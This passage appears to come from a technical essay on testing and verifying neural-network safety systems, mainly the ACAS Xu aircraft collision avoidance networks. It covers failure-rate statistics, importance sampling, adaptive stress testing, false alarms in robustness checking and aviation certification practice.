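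The choice of encounters makes a large difference for ACAS Xu. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports an NMAC probability of 0.0001272 over 1.5 million simulated encounters, or about 191 NMACs. That probability is about 11 times the rate that Bak and Tran found at the same altitude with evenly spread starting conditions, and about 2,700 times their rate at different altitudes. The 2018 simulations also used an earlier, larger network and included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, so the choice of encounters explains only part of the difference.

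Comparisons between systems also depend on which encounters are used. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that, across different encounter sets, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by 17% to 54% compared with its predecessor, TCAS.

### How many runs are enough

If each independent run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

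(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,  so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. For n runs, one failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is about 3/p:

- At Bak and Tran's same-altitude rate of 17.07 collisions per 1.5 million runs, a reviewer needs about 264,000 runs.
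- At their rate for different altitudes, 0.07 per 1.5 million, a reviewer needs about 64 million.

The second number is uncertain because Bak and Tran's average of 0.07 comes from 100 batches, which is only about seven collisions. The true rate could therefore plausibly be half or twice as high, and the number of runs needed is somewhere between 31 and 160 million. A reviewer who ran a single batch of 1.5 million would have a 93% chance of seeing no collisions.

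False alarms are much easier to measure because the solver supplies the counterexamples to check. Replaying about 100 of them, chosen at random, gives the share that are false alarms to within 10 percentage points, and replaying about 400 gives it to within 5.

Comparing two systems takes more data. In a later test with 10 million encounters, the 2018 study reports about 1,451 NMACs for its final networks and about 1,472 for the table they replace. If the two had been tested on separate random samples, chance alone would often produce a difference of 50 or more. They were tested on the same encounters, so the useful figure is the number of encounters in which only one of them failed.

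This arithmetic assumes independent runs, but successive camera images from one drive are not independent. For a rate per drive, n is the number of drives.

### What directed search adds

Katz and colleagues note that if the probability of an NMAC is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of simulations by choosing dangerous encounters more often and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a very fast intruder, and 1% of those end in an NMAC. The overall rate is one in a million, so ordinary sampling needs about three million runs to be likely to see one. If the reviewer makes half of all simulated intruders very fast, 10,000 runs should produce about 50 NMACs. Each gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. The estimate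 will usually be too low if failures also occur in encounters that the biased sample rarely includes.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for a system's most likely failure. A reinforcement learning program controls the random events in a simulation, such as sensor errors. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets the program's reward at each time step to the logarithm of that step's probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole path's probability, so the path to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with the highest total is the most likely one. The method gives an engineer a realistic failure to study but doesn't estimate the failure rate.

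Bak and Tran's backward search finds collisions however unlikely they are, including some at speeds where their random runs had found none. A directed search can therefore find missed hazards long before random sampling would, but it can't measure how common they are. If it finds nothing, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the cases weren't chosen at random.

### When only people can judge

No formula like m can decide whether a counterexample for an image is a false alarm. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues tried to count false alarms for α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), using pixel boxes around handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They treated a counterexample as a false alarm if a domain expert would accept the network's new label, for example because the altered 0 now also looks like a 6.

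People could not judge thousands of images, so a group of other classifiers replaced the expert. A label was acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers chose it for digits, or at least four of 13 for photographs. The published false alarm shares are 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these match the counts for only one digit network (48 of 695 counterexamples) and one photograph network (12 of 615). Combining all the published counts gives 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

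The researchers then checked the results for those two networks by hand:

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False alarms according to the classifiers | 48 | 12 |
| False alarms according to the hand check | 79 | 35 |
| False alarms found by both | 35 | 8 |

The share for digits, determined by hand, is 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. The classifiers used as the judge were themselves a proxy, and they missed more than half of the false alarms and excused 13 real faults.

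A reviewer can correct for an imperfect judge whose error rates are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 for cases where a language model grades answers, but it works for any judge that says yes or no:

corrected share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of counterexamples that the judge labels as false alarms, q₁ is the share of false alarms it labels correctly, and q₀ is the share of real faults it labels correctly. The hand check for digits gives q₁ = 35/79 = 0.443 and q₀ = 603/616 = 0.979. Applying the formula to all the digit networks raises the estimated share of false alarms from 5.7% to about 8.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 12%.

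This assumes that the classifiers judge every network's counterexamples equally well, although the hand check covered only one network and one box size. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration for several models is unreliable when the judge's quality differs between them. The formula also treats human judgement as the truth, but people often disagree about altered digits.

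Afzal and colleagues also reran the verifier, set to ignore any label that the classifiers had accepted for the original image. For the hand-checked digit network, the number of images with a counterexample fell only from 695 to 682, while the number with a real fault rose from 616 to 660, so the share of false alarms fell to 3.2%. Many of the images with a spurious counterexample therefore had a real fault elsewhere in the same box. A reviewer who finds a spurious counterexample should exclude it and search again before dismissing the query.

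Experts can also dismiss a counterexample too early. In *DeepSafe* (2017), ACAS Xu specialists considered the counterexamples found for one of the system's networks to be border cases of little importance. They may have been right, but they were judging single advisories, and only simulating the rest of the encounter could show whether the counterexamples mattered.

### What aviation asks for

Katz and colleagues describe an approval process in which a collision avoidance system is accepted mainly for its measured performance. Standards committees with members from regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers agree on the system's goals, operating environment, required performance and tests. The main safety measure is the *risk ratio*, which Bak and Tran criticised and which compares NMACs with and without the system. The committees also look at unnecessary alerts and reversed advisories,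 so the process measures errors in both directions.

Flight tests have a different purpose. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check the simulator, and then spent nine months flying the system in ordinary traffic. Even if the 279 encounters had been random and none had failed, the 3/n bound would only put the failure rate below about 1%.

Monitoring continues after approval. The system broadcasts each manoeuvre it advises, and organisations collect these reports to look for problems. The reports are good evidence about false alarms in real traffic. But the system sends no report when it fails to alert, so evidence of missed hazards has to come from other sources, such as radar.

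Katz and colleagues expect that certifying neural networks will need new procedures that consider the whole system. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues likewise call for mandatory standards and criticise the field for verifying models rather than the systems that contain them.

An audit may also have to start again after each retraining, because a proof or measured disagreement rate for one network may not hold for its replacement. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found that the share of provable cases can vary widely between networks that differ only in the random seed used for training.
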